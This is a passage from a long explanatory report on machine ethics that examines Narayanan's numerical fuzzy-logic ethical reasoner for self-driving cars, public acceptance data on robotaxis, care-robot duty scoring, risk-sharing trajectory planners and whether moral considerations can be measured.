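# Public acceptance of numerical ethics in robots, and the evidence that would justify trust

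## The question and the terms it uses

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines principles for telling right from wrong, so that they can judge their own actions before carrying them out. It is narrower than the ethics of technology, which also covers whether people should build certain machines and how to design them. Machine ethics matters in practice because self-driving cars, care robots and armed drones can injure people, and sometimes no human has time to step in.

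Ajit Narayanan, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, ended his 2023 review of the field, *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, by predicting that moral machines would lead to new theories of ethics based on numbers. He wondered whether humans could accept such an ethics, and so assure themselves that robots are trustworthy, as robots spread into all parts of society over the next 10 to 20 years.

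Human moral reasoning is largely qualitative. People call a promise binding or an injury grave, but seldom put a figure on either. He therefore expected critics to call numerical ethics "ethics by numbers". He replied that it may be "the only way to go", since machines work in and on numbers. Four years earlier, in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control?* (2019), he had written nearly the same sentence with the milder ending "the best way to go".

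The change of wording leaves the public with fewer options. If numbers are merely the best tool, people can reject them and ask for the second best, but if machines can have no other ethics, rejecting numbers means rejecting moral machines altogether.

### Robots, reasoners and numbers

A *cognitive robot* is a robot that senses, learns and reasons well enough to do complex tasks without step-by-step human control. Self-driving cars are one example. A robot needs a body that senses and acts in the world. The body need not look human, as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers notes in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018).

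An *ethical reasoner* is the part of such a machine that judges whether an action is morally permissible, as distinct from the part that controls movement. In Narayanan's 2019 example, a person is driving along a multi-lane highway at 50 mph while the car's sensors track the speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the position in the lane. The control system handles the engineering problem of determining the readings at which an accident would become likely enough for the car to take the wheel. The ethical reasoner judges when it is morally acceptable to take the wheel from someone who is entitled to hold it.

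Narayanan states that the division has a limit, because a robot cannot decide about something it has not sensed. He asks whether the early deaths involving automated cars happened because the cars had no ethical component. In one of them, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. An ethical component probably would not have helped, since it would never have received the trailer as an input.

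Having an ethical reasoner does not make a robot a moral person. A writer on Robohub uses the term "full ethical agent" only for beings that can both make moral judgements and account for them, which so far means adult humans of sound mind. The same writer accepts that a robot can reason about ethics in a more limited sense if it simulates the results of its possible actions and chooses among them by rules that someone has written in. This report uses *moral compliance* to mean that a machine applies moral rules people have already settled and makes no new moral judgement.

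Narayanan thinks compliance is not enough. A command never to harm a cyclist works well, but it gives the car no guidance when the only way to avoid the cyclist is to swerve into a mother and child on the pavement.

*Metric-based ethics* is moral reasoning that gives numerical values to considerations such as duty, harm and autonomy and combines them by calculation. In Narayanan's prototype, a curve called a *membership function* converts a sensor reading into a degree between 0 and 1, so that 60 mph, for instance, counts as high risk to degree 0.5. A speed limit is not metric-based ethics, even though it contains a number, because a car that obeys it does not weigh one consideration against another. Scientific American traces the idea of metric-based ethics to the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who held that ethical decisions are a matter of "moral arithmetic".

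### Duties and results

In *deontological* ethics, whether an action is right depends on duties and rules. In *consequentialist* ethics, it depends on the action's results. *Utilitarian* ethics is the version of consequentialism in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare.

Suppose that on the same highway, the driver has drifted towards the edge of the lane and is closing fast on the car ahead. A deontologist would consider the car's duties. It may have a duty to protect life, which would require it to take over, and it may also have a duty not to override a competent adult, which would require it to hold back. A consequentialist would compare the results of each choice, weighing the collision and injuries against the driver's loss of control over the journey. The two views often agree, but they disagree when the danger is slight and the driver plainly wants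 to be left alone.

Narayanan built both views into his design. One reasoner rates taking control from the driver as right or wrong, based on the car's duty in the situation its sensors detect. Another rates it as good or bad, based on the effect on the driver's autonomy. Many people would instead call respecting the driver's autonomy a duty and avoiding the crash a result, so someone has to decide which consideration belongs to which reasoner before any calculation starts.

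The design also shows that metric-based ethics differs from utilitarian ethics. A utilitarian adds up welfare, whereas Narayanan's machine also assigns a number to duty. This affects how to interpret the evidence, because a person who dislikes a car that sacrifices one person to save five may object to the sacrifice but not to the use of numbers.

### Levels 0 to 7

In 2014 SAE International, a standards body for the automotive industry, published a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. Narayanan found no comparable scale for cognitive robots, so he adapted this one and added two levels.

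| Level | Cars (SAE) | Robots (Narayanan) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | A human guides and controls the robot fully |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | A human supports the robot in some functions |
| 2 | The car helps with both; the driver keeps watch | The robot supports humans in specified situations |
| 3 | The car drives; the driver must be ready to take over | A human can hand over control and take it back |
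| 4 | The car drives even if the human ignores a request to intervene | A human is present but not necessarily in control |
| 5 | The car makes the whole journey alone | No human takes part in any task |
| 6 | – | The robot has a moral sense of when to act alone, and hands control back when morally undecided |
| 7 | – | The robot decides alone whether its actions are right or wrong |

Cognitive robots start at level 3 in this scheme, and Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4. When Narayanan wrote, no standard included a machine's sense of right and wrong, so levels 6 and 7 are his own proposals.

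The ladder simplifies by putting two different things on one scale. Levels 0 to 5 rank how much of the work the human still does, while levels 6 and 7 concern who makes the moral judgement. The two need not rise together, since the car in Narayanan's own highway example has both a human driver and an ethical reasoner.

Level 6 is also difficult to use when time is short. A care robot that is unsure whether to override a patient's refusal of medicine can call a nurse, but the car heading for the cyclist has no time to get help. Narayanan says that a system that hands back control too late for the driver to react is less trustworthy than one that makes a reasoned decision. In fast emergencies, the choice is therefore between level 7 and a machine that makes no moral decision.

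### Acceptance, trust and warranted trust

Narayanan's closing question conflates the public's willingness to accept these machines with the assurance that they are trustworthy. Three terms help to distinguish the two.

*Acceptance* is willingness to let a machine operate or decide in a given role. *Trust* is willingness to rely on a machine when its failure could cause harm. Kuipers adopts a similar definition from the research literature, in which trusting means accepting vulnerability because one expects good behaviour. *Warranted trust* is trust supported by evidence that the machine will behave as expected. Kuipers holds that robots must show they are trustworthy before society accepts them. That is a sound demand, but people sometimes accept machines that have not met it and reject machines that have.

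Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record, but most people would rather avoid them. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It counts 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for the human benchmark.

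The company made these calculations itself and concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. Its staff also wrote the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of several operators, compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. Its results lend some support to the company's findings, but its method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

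Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. Unfamiliarity explains part of this. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not, although people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have taken a ride.

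But having driverless cars on local streets does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 residents surveyed in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, doubted that robotaxi services were safe. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade. Of the respondents who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars already meet that condition.

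Some of this reluctance has little to do with the car's behaviour. A person can believe a robotaxi is safe and still oppose it for the sake of taxi drivers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed the answers of 4,631 American adults. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle, 85% expected job losses, and 46% expected a wider gap between high and low incomes. The answers date from late 2021, according to Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026).

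Acceptance also depends on the robot's role. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over those years while comfort with robotaxis fell. A single figure for "acceptance of robots" would hide these opposite trends.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the opposite case, in a staged fire. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked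 doorway everyone had entered through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot guide during an emergency, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly minutes before. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just failed. Volunteers began to question the directions only when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

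The study was small, and a hidden researcher steered the robot, so the volunteers were trusting something less capable than it looked. They may also have guessed that a university would not let them be harmed. Still, in a talk eight years later, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, one of the experimenters again concluded from the group's work that people tend to rely on robots when they should not (Wagner, 2024).

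The level of public acceptance is not evidence of whether a robot deserves to be accepted.

### Three questions inside acceptance

The term "acceptance" needs to be broken down. Narayanan's 2019 paper describes a dilemma in which a child is crossing the road, the car cannot stop in time, and swerving would almost certainly kill an adult on the pavement. The car's reasoner uses the risk of death on each path and the age of the pedestrian ahead as inputs, and it leans towards swerving when that pedestrian is young. If a pollster described this car and most people said they would not accept it, they could be rejecting at least three different things.

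**May a machine decide at all?** Some people will hold that no machine should choose who lives, however well it chooses. Better numbers would not persuade them, but giving a human the final say might. The best evidence on this objection comes from experiments that keep the decision the same and vary only whether a person or a machine makes it. Surveys and studies of people using real robots also help if they cover moral decisions. The Pew question does not, and someone who is happy to let a car steer may still object to letting it choose a victim.

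**May it decide by calculation?** Some people might let a machine decide but object to a procedure that gives a child's life a score. To detect this objection, an experimenter has to keep the machine and its decision the same and vary only how it reaches that decision. Institutions that already score moral considerations are also relevant, because they show whether people will tolerate such scores when humans assign them. If Narayanan is right that machines can have no other ethics, anyone who firmly rejects decisions by calculation is in effect rejecting moral machines of any kind.

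**Is this particular rule acceptable?** A third group may accept machines and arithmetic but object to using age. Their complaint is the easiest to meet, because a designer can delete the input or change its weight. It is also the most likely to recur in another form, since any replacement rule will have its own opponents. Surveys of moral preferences are relevant to this question, as are laws that forbid certain grounds for decisions or determine who may set the numbers.

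Studies often ask about all of this at once, so a "no" to the car in the dilemma could reflect any of the three objections. A "yes" may show that people approve of the rule, but it isn't evidence that the car will follow it on a wet night with a dirty sensor. That evidence has to come from tests before release and from the record on the road.

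## How a numerical ethical reasoner reaches a decision

Narayanan's 2019 paper lists every curve and parameter of his reasoner, so a reader can follow and repeat its calculations from the sensor readings to the decision. He built it in MATLAB, an engineering software package, and ran it only in simulation. The reasoner uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "this speed is risky" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

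### From three readings to one number

The reasoner takes three inputs: speed, distance to the vehicle ahead, and position in the lane. Speed ranges from 0 to 100 mph. The other two are each rated from 1 to 10, and a high rating means danger because the car is close to the vehicle in front or to the edge of its lane.

Membership functions convert each reading into a low-risk degree and a high-risk degree. For speed, the high-risk degree stays at 0 up to 40 mph, then rises linearly to 1 at 80 mph, while the low-risk degree falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. Distance changes from low to high risk between 5 and 6. The lane curves overlap oddly, since both degrees equal 1 at a lane reading of 8, which makes the car's position both fully low-risk and fully high-risk.

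The three pairs of degrees go to both the right/wrong reasoner and the good/bad reasoner. Each has two principles:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, taking control is wrong (in the other reasoner, bad).
- If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, taking control is right (in the other reasoner, good).

A principle *fires* to the degree that its weakest condition holds. If two readings are high risk to degree 0.9 and the third only to degree 0.2, the second principle fires at 0.2.

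The next step turns these degrees into a number. "Wrong" and "right" each have a curve on an output scale from 1 to 10, with "wrong" towards the bottom and "right" towards the top. The software cuts off each curve at the height at which its principle fired, lays the two shapes over each other and finds the point where the combined shape would balance. That point is the *centroid*:

output = ∫ y·m(y) dy ÷ ∫ m(y) dy

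Here y is a position on the output scale and m(y) is the height of the combined shape at that position.

A controller then repeats the procedure on the two outputs, using two principles: the car should take control if doing so is right and good, and should not if doing so is wrong and bad. Narayanan calls these principles virtuous, after the tradition in ethics that starts from good character, because a good controller would consider both duty and consequences. He reads a final number of 6 or more as "take control", a number below 5 as "do not take control", and anything in between as a grey state.

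### One car, two speed curves

Suppose the car is travelling at 70 mph, with a lane reading of 7.5 and a distance reading of 5.5. The table gives the degrees under the published speed curve and under a second curve on which risk rises between 40 and 100 mph.

| | High risk, 40–80 curve | Low risk, 40–80 curve | High risk, 40–100 curve | Low risk, 40–100 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 70 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
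| Lane 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distance 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Principle fires at | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the published curve, "taking control is right" fires at 0.5 and "taking control is wrong" at 0.25. The right/wrong reasoner then outputs about 6.2 and the good/bad reasoner about 6.1. The controller computes about 6.3 from these outputs, so the car should take control.

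Now suppose another designer thinks 80 mph is too low to count as fully dangerous, and stretches the curve to 100 mph in both reasoners. The opposing principles then fire equally, every output is exactly 5.5, and the verdict is grey, even though the road, the driver and all six principles are unchanged.

Narayanan calls his principles uncontroversial, and they are hard to disagree with. He says he chose the parameters for demonstration and that the designers of real vehicles should choose their own. But in a case like this one, the parameters determine the decision. Two designers could agree on every principle and still build cars that treat the same driver differently, and their disagreement would look like a technical one about motorway speeds.

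The good/bad reasoner is supposed to represent the effect on the driver's autonomy, but none of its inputs concerns the driver, so it cannot distinguish someone who is asleep from someone who is alert and has chosen to drive fast. It uses the same three readings as the right/wrong reasoner, the same conditions in its principles and, apart from what looks like a misprint, the same input curves. The two reasoners therefore always fire together, and duty and consequences can never conflict in the highway version.

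### Twenty grey samples

Narayanan tested the system by running it for 10 units of simulated time, while speed went through one full cycle of its range, lane position through two and distance through four. The run produced 308 samples. The controller's output meant "do not take control" in 227 of them (73.7%) and "take control" in 61 (19.8%), and was grey in the other 20 (6.5%).

These percentages are shares of the simulation's samples, not of driving time. The simulation sampled more often when the outputs were changing quickly than when they were steady, so a long steady stretch could contribute very few samples.

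He then gave the samples to a rule-learning algorithm called NNge, which groups similar examples into ranges of values. It produced three rules:

| Verdict | Distance | Lane | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take control | 0–6 | 0–8.25 | 0–79.9 |
| Grey | 0.48–9.86 | any | any |
| Take control | 5–10 | 8.04–10 | 66.1–85.4 |

Each rule also sets ranges for the outputs of the two reasoners. The grey rule requires both to equal 5.5. Narayanan interprets the grey state as one with mitigating circumstances, such as a low speed or a low risk of collision.

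The output of 5.5 may be a software default. According to MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, the software sets the output to the middle of its range when no principle fires, which is 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The documentation describes a later release than the 2015 one Narayanan used, but the default matches Narayanan's output exactly.

A perfect tie, like the one in the example, would also give 5.5. But a tie requires both principles to fire, which can happen only when the distance reading is between 5 and 6. The grey rule covers distances from 0.48 to 9.86, so no principle can have fired in some of the 20 grey samples.

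If every combination of the three readings counts equally, neither principle fires in about half of them. One example is a car travelling at 60 mph in the centre of its lane, about to hit the vehicle in front. "Taking control is right" cannot fire because the car's lane position is safe, and "taking control is wrong" cannot fire because the distance is dangerous. The system outputs 5.5, the same number as for a finely balanced case, although most people would call this an emergency.

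A designer could fill the gap with more principles, for instance that a dangerous distance alone justifies taking control. But the original principles are uncontroversial because they cover only extreme cases. To write principles for the cases in between, the designer has to decide how much danger justifies overriding a driver when the other signs are good, and people will disagree about that.

### What 100% accuracy measures

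NNge classified all 308 samples correctly. It did so again under tenfold cross-validation, which trains the algorithm on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, repeating the process for each tenth. Narayanan concludes that the learned rules are effective and reliable.

Neural networks learned the task less easily. His first one labelled every grey sample "take control". A slightly larger network learned all 308 samples and then scored 95.13% in cross-validation, only slightly above the 93.5% it would have scored by getting every grey sample wrong and everything else right. It identified only 5 of the 20 grey samples and labelled 9 of the other 15 "take control". Much longer training raised the score to 98.43%.

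None of these scores measures moral accuracy, because no person judged the 308 cases. The labels came from dividing the controller's output at 5 and 6. The controller calculates that output from the outputs of the two reasoners. The learner was given both of those, along with the sensor readings, so it had all the information it needed to recover the labels. If Narayanan had reversed the principles, so that the car took control from safe drivers and left dangerous ones alone, a learner could have recovered those labels just as well.

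Cross-validation guards against a learner that memorises its examples, but it does not solve this problem because all of the samples came from one continuous run, so a sample in the test portion often had a nearly identical one in the training portion. The learned rules are also less complete than one would expect from the score. None of the three rules covers the car in the worked example, although the reasoner itself gives a clear "take control".

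Narayanan's cluster analysis placed the controller's output closer to the right/wrong reasoner than to the good/bad one. He suggests that this emphasis on duty may suit cars, while robots that nurse elderly people might favour consequences. But a regression on the same samples gave the good/bad reasoner the larger coefficient, 0.67 against 0.22. He may have mixed up some labels, since the output ranges in the learned rules fit the published curves only if the two reasoners' names are swapped. Even if the labels are correct, the comparison cannot show whether the system favours duty or consequences, because the two reasoners fire together and differ only in the shapes of their output curves.

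### Whether self-generated data removes bias

Narayanan calls his system "autometric" because it generates its own data for learning moral rules. He argues that this reduces human bias, since machines can absorb prejudices from data that people supply. In his 2023 review, he describes later work that used a fuzzy simulation to generate a thousand sample cases, from which a car or a battlefield drone could learn to make moral judgements in new situations.

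He is right about one source of bias. A reasoner that never sees past human decisions cannot copy the prejudices in them.

But the designer's own views enter earlier. The parameter table for the highway reasoner contains 72 numbers. Many of them only mark the ends of a scale, but a person chose all of them, along with the three inputs, the principles and the cuts at 5 and 6. These choices shape every sample the simulation produces, so a thousand samples from the same curves would all repeat the same judgement. Under the stretched speed curve, for example, the car at 70 mph would have entered the training data as a grey case, and the learner would have treated that label as correct.

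Narayanan accepts that people must supply the initial principles and curves. He suggests that a machine could later try other curves using evolutionary algorithms. These test variations and keep the most successful, though someone would still have to define success.

The main advantage of the design is that anyone can inspect it, which doesn't remove the bias but makes it easier to find. A critic can find the number 80 in the table, argue that it should be 100 and work out which verdicts would change. This is much harder with a neural network trained on millions of human decisions, because no single number in it corresponds to the disputed judgement.

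### The child and the pavement

Narayanan adapted the design for the dilemma of the child in the road and the adult on the pavement. The right/wrong reasoner handles the two risks of death, each rated on a scale of 1 to 10. If going straight is high risk and swerving is low risk, swerving is right. In the reverse case, swerving is wrong. The good/bad reasoner handles age and rates avoiding a young pedestrian as good. People count as fully young up to age 20 and as not young at all from age 30.

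The simulation gave 26 samples, with a mean output of 5.52 and a median of 6.02. Narayanan used the median as the threshold between "brake and go straight ahead" and "brake and swerve", so about half of the cases had to come out as "swerve", whatever the principles implied.

NNge again produced three rules. Put simply, the car goes straight ahead if the pedestrian is over 30. It swerves for someone aged 20 or under if going straight carries a risk of at least 3.6 and swerving is clearly right. But it goes straight, even if the pedestrian is young, when the risk of death from swerving is about 8 or more and swerving is not clearly right.

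The last rule covers the dilemma as Narayanan describes it. When both risks are high, neither principle about risk applies, so the reasoner that handles them outputs its default of 5.5. Only age can then change the result. For a ten-year-old, the published curves give a final output of about 5.96, just under the cutoff, so the car stays on course and hits the child. If Narayanan had used the mean as the cutoff instead of another kind of average, the car would have swerved and hit the adult.

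The system also has no input for the age of the person on the pavement, so it might swerve away from a teenager and into a toddler without distinguishing between them.

Narayanan's general reply to critics is that people will always disagree about dilemmas, and what matters is that the car can give reasons, which designers can then improve. Transparency helps here because it lets an outsider discover the problem with the median. But an honest explanation of this decision would be that 5.96 is less than 6.02, and a bereaved parent would be unlikely to accept that as a reason.

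An interviewee in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* calls the premise of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed", and describes the hard cases as exceptional situations in which a car cannot meet its obligations to everyone at once. In Germany, a manufacturer could not use a reasoner that weighs victims by age, because the rules forbid automated cars to do so.

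### Connecting the reasoner to the controls

How these verdicts affect a driver or a pedestrian depends on how the reasoner connects to the system that steers and brakes. Narayanan describes three ways to connect them.

With *zero coupling*, the reasoner has no influence on the machine and only produces a moral commentary on what the controls are doing, which engineers can study afterwards. With *parallel coupling*, the controls and the reasoner each produce an output, and the machine combines the two before it acts. With *serial coupling*, the machine acts only if the reasoner first approves the proposed action. Narayanan imagines that the law may one day require parallel or serial coupling in every machine that can harm people.

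The same reasoner would be a very different product under each arrangement. Under zero coupling it decides nothing and serves as a kind of flight recorder, so even someone who thinks no machine should make moral decisions could accept it. A mistake would produce a misleading report but would not injure anyone.

Parallel coupling needs a rule for combining the outputs, and Narayanan does not supply one. If the controls call for emergency braking and the reasoner returns 5.5, the car has to give that number some weight. Whoever sets the weight makes another moral choice, outside the reasoner.

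Serial coupling gives the reasoner a veto, which is dangerous when its principles neither approve nor forbid an action. In the earlier example of a car about to hit the vehicle in front, the reasoner would return this grey result for taking control. The car would crash if it waited for approval, but if it treated grey as approval, it would act without any moral judgement whenever the principles gave no guidance. A serial design might also make the control system wait for a slower reasoner, as Narayanan expects the control system to use many more sensors and sample them much faster.

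In his simulation, the reasoner's output never affected a vehicle, which corresponds to zero coupling. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about whether a car with this reasoner would crash less often or override its driver more often than a car without one.

### Scored duties in a care robot

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson also give numbers to duties, but they start from cases that people have already judged. Their example is a patient who refuses medicine. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to decide when to remind the patient and when to notify an overseer, typically a doctor.

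The robot has three duties: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for each duty. In the Andersons' earlier medical work, the scores ran from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for fully satisfying it.

The scores change over time. The overseer enters the time for the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it and how long that harm would take to develop, along with the same figures for the lost benefit. Suppose the harm would build evenly to its maximum over eight hours. After one hour the violation is slight, and another reminder might be mere nagging. After six hours the violation is much greater, and the robot may have to contact the overseer. Missing a vitamin pill might never be serious enough to require that contact.

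The robot applies a learned principle to the scores rather than simply adding them up. If accepting a refusal scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for autonomy, while another reminder scores +1 and −1, the totals are equal. The Andersons' algorithm had learned that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm, or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The robot gives the reminder because preventing harm takes precedence. Someone who dislikes trading moral considerations against each other on a single scale might find this easier to accept than Narayanan's averaging.

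The principle in the medical version also has a better source, because the algorithm learned it from four cases on which ethicists agreed, so the labels came from outside the system. The principle then gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases, though the domain is tiny. The Andersons accept the limit this implies, writing in Scientific American that machines should not make autonomous decisions at all where ethicists do not agree. That would rule out autonomous decisions in the dilemma of the child and the pavement.

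People may disagree about what a care robot should do when a resident hasn't taken their medicine. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a case in which a resident has acknowledged the robot's reminder but not taken the dose. The robot can report this to a care worker, remind the resident again or just record it. It scores each option for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, checks it against fixed rules and compares it with cases judged by a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience.

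The designers also gave the robot an adjustable "character", a set of numbers for how much it values autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it will take. The robot can break one of its rules only if doing so fits this character and the practitioner's judgements support it. A care home that prizes independence could therefore run the same robot with different settings from one that puts health first. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that this is necessary because moral expectations vary from place to place. The settings are meant to change the moral verdict, whereas in Narayanan's reasoner a change of curve does so as a side effect.

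The scores still contain assumptions that the settings don't show. Recording a missed dose counts in favour of autonomy because the designers assume that the resident meant to miss it. If she forgot, the robot wrongly counts the recording as respect for her choice.

### Sharing out risk on the road

Another line of research, on self-driving cars, doesn't use a separate ethical reasoner. A self-driving car constantly compares possible *trajectories*, the paths it could take over the next few seconds, and scores each one on things like delay and discomfort. Engineers can add to that score the risk that each path imposes on other people. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner of this kind that aims to distribute risk fairly among all road users. They believe it is the first to follow the 20 recommendations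 of a European Commission expert group and also work in traffic situations generally.

Risk here combines how likely a collision is with how much harm it would do. The moral question therefore arises much earlier than in Narayanan's dilemma. A car overtaking a cyclist must choose how much room to leave, and moving over protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The car is dividing risk among road users even though nobody is about to die, and it does so thousands of times on an ordinary journey.

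"Fair" can mean several things. Suppose one path gives the cyclist a 4% chance of serious injury and the car's passenger none, while another gives each of them a 3% chance. The first path has the lower total risk, 4% against 6%. The second shares the risk equally and is also better for whoever is worst off, whose risk is 3% instead of 4%. A planner that uses more than one of these standards needs weights to combine them, and a small change in the weights can change which path it chooses, just as a small change in the speed curve changed Narayanan's verdict.

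Designers must also decide whose risk the car should count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, minimising risk as it appears from the car's position or from someone else's. The paper argues that existing planners ignore these differences in perspective. It also acknowledges that ethics is harder to optimise than safety or travel time, because it is difficult to define objectively and therefore difficult to measure.

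Trajectory planning avoids some of the problems of a separate reasoner. The planner assigns every path a cost, so there is no equivalent of the default 5.5, and it can compare risks without ranking lives by age. It also avoids the coupling problem, because the moral calculation is part of the steering. But this also means that nobody can test the ethics by having it only comment on the driving before it controls the car. A passenger who objects to how the car distributes risk cannot turn off the moral calculation and still have the car drive itself.

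## Whether moral considerations can be measured, and where institutions already score them

The designers of these care robots and driving systems put numbers on moral considerations because they found it useful. Narayanan goes further and claims that machines can have only numerical ethics.

### The "only way to go" argument

Narayanan compresses his argument into one sentence near the end of his review. Spelled out, it has three steps:

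1. Machines work in and on numbers.
2. A moral machine must therefore represent morality in numbers and calculate its verdicts.
3. People must therefore accept metric-based ethics or go without moral machines.

Digital computers run on numbers, but the argument that robot ethics must therefore be numerical relies on two different senses of "numbers". A computer stores the letter A as 65, yet storing a love letter on a laptop does not involve calculating anything about love. Similarly, a care robot can store the rule "never enter a bedroom without permission" as digits and obey it by comparing digits. The robot does not weigh the rule against anything, so it is not using metric-based ethics. If running on measurable quantities were enough to make ethics numerical, human ethics would be numerical too, since neurons fire at measurable rates.

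Narayanan's own review contains counterexamples, which suit ordinary computers but require no score for duty or harm. A program called SIROCCO retrieves past ethical cases that resemble a new one. Some researchers use theorem proving, in which an action counts as correct if the program can derive it from a set of axioms. Others use constraint satisfaction, in which the program looks for an action that breaks no rule.

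He rejects them for other reasons. Case retrieval mainly helps people to reason, theorem provers can do only what their programmers specified, and constraint programs assume a complete picture of the world, which a car on a wet night does not have. These reasons support his 2019 claim that a numerical method would work better, but they do not show that the alternatives are impossible.

He also argues that fixed rules fail when two of them conflict, but a designer can rank the rules. Suppose a care robot ranks preventing serious injury first, respecting a refusal second and keeping to the schedule third. It compares its options on injury and considers refusals only if the options tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Philosophers call this a *lexical ordering*. The robot can then resolve conflicts between duties without calculating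 how much autonomy a given amount of harm is worth.

Lexical orderings work poorly under uncertainty. Overtaking a tractor always adds some risk of injury, so a car that puts safety strictly first would follow the tractor until it left the road. The designer could program the car to ignore small differences in risk, but then the ranking can become circular, which never happens with a weighted sum. Suppose three routes carry risks of 10, 16 and 22 injuries per million trips and take 30, 20 and 10 minutes, and any difference below 10 injuries counts as a tie. The car ranks the 20-minute route above the 30-minute one, and the 10-minute route above the 20-minute one, because each is faster and the risks tie. But it ranks the 30-minute route above the 10-minute one, because the 30-minute route is safer by 12 injuries per million trips, which is too large a difference to count as a tie.

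Narayanan has a point that machines acting under uncertainty need some way to handle amounts of risk, but they can do this without metric-based ethics. A designer can set a ceiling on risk and have the robot apply ranked rules beneath it. Like a speed limit, the ceiling reflects a trade-off that people made when they chose the figure, and the robot only has to stay under it.

The choice in the third step is also too narrow. Even if calculation were the only route to machine morality, people could use rule-following robots where rules are enough and make the remaining decisions themselves. As Narayanan says, people may not have time to decide in an emergency, but a care robot faces no emergency for most of its day.

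Neural networks can also use numbers to answer moral questions without being given scores for moral considerations. A language model computes each word of its answer from billions of numbers, but its designers never wrote in a value for duty or autonomy. Narayanan complains that such networks are hard to interpret. That is a fair objection to using them, but it doesn't show that every moral machine must score moral considerations.

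### Bentham's calculus and what measurement requires

Metric-based ethics descends from the calculus that Jeremy Bentham set out in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). To judge an action, one assesses each pleasure and pain it causes by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, whether it will lead to more of the same or to its opposite, and how many people it affects. Subtracting the total pain from the total pleasure gives the verdict. Bentham offered this as a standard to approximate and did not expect anyone to go through it before every moral judgement.

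Writing in Scientific American, the Andersons concede that most ethicists find Bentham's utilitarianism incomplete, since it handles justice badly and can justify sacrificing one person for the majority. They still think it shows that a plausible ethical theory is computable in principle. That is true if someone can supply the inputs, but Bentham gave no way to measure the intensity of a pleasure or pain, so a computer would have no figure for it to add.

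John Stuart Mill, whom the Andersons pair with Bentham, held that some pleasures are so much higher in quality that no amount of a lower one could make up for losing them, which is closer to ranking pleasures than to adding them up.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens explained in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that which arithmetic makes sense for a number depends on its scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only order. Runners who finish first, second and third might be a second apart or an hour apart. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so averaging makes sense. A *ratio* scale, such as kilograms, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

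People can often rank moral considerations. Most would agree that missing a heart drug is worse than missing a painkiller, and that missing a painkiller is worse than missing a vitamin. It is much harder to say whether the two differences in severity are equal.

Suppose a patient refuses a painkiller and the robot can either accept the refusal or call a nurse. The designer rates each option low, medium or high on respect for autonomy and on prevention of harm, converts the ratings to 1, 2 and 3, and adds them. A colleague uses the same ratings but converts those for prevention of harm to 1, 4 and 9.

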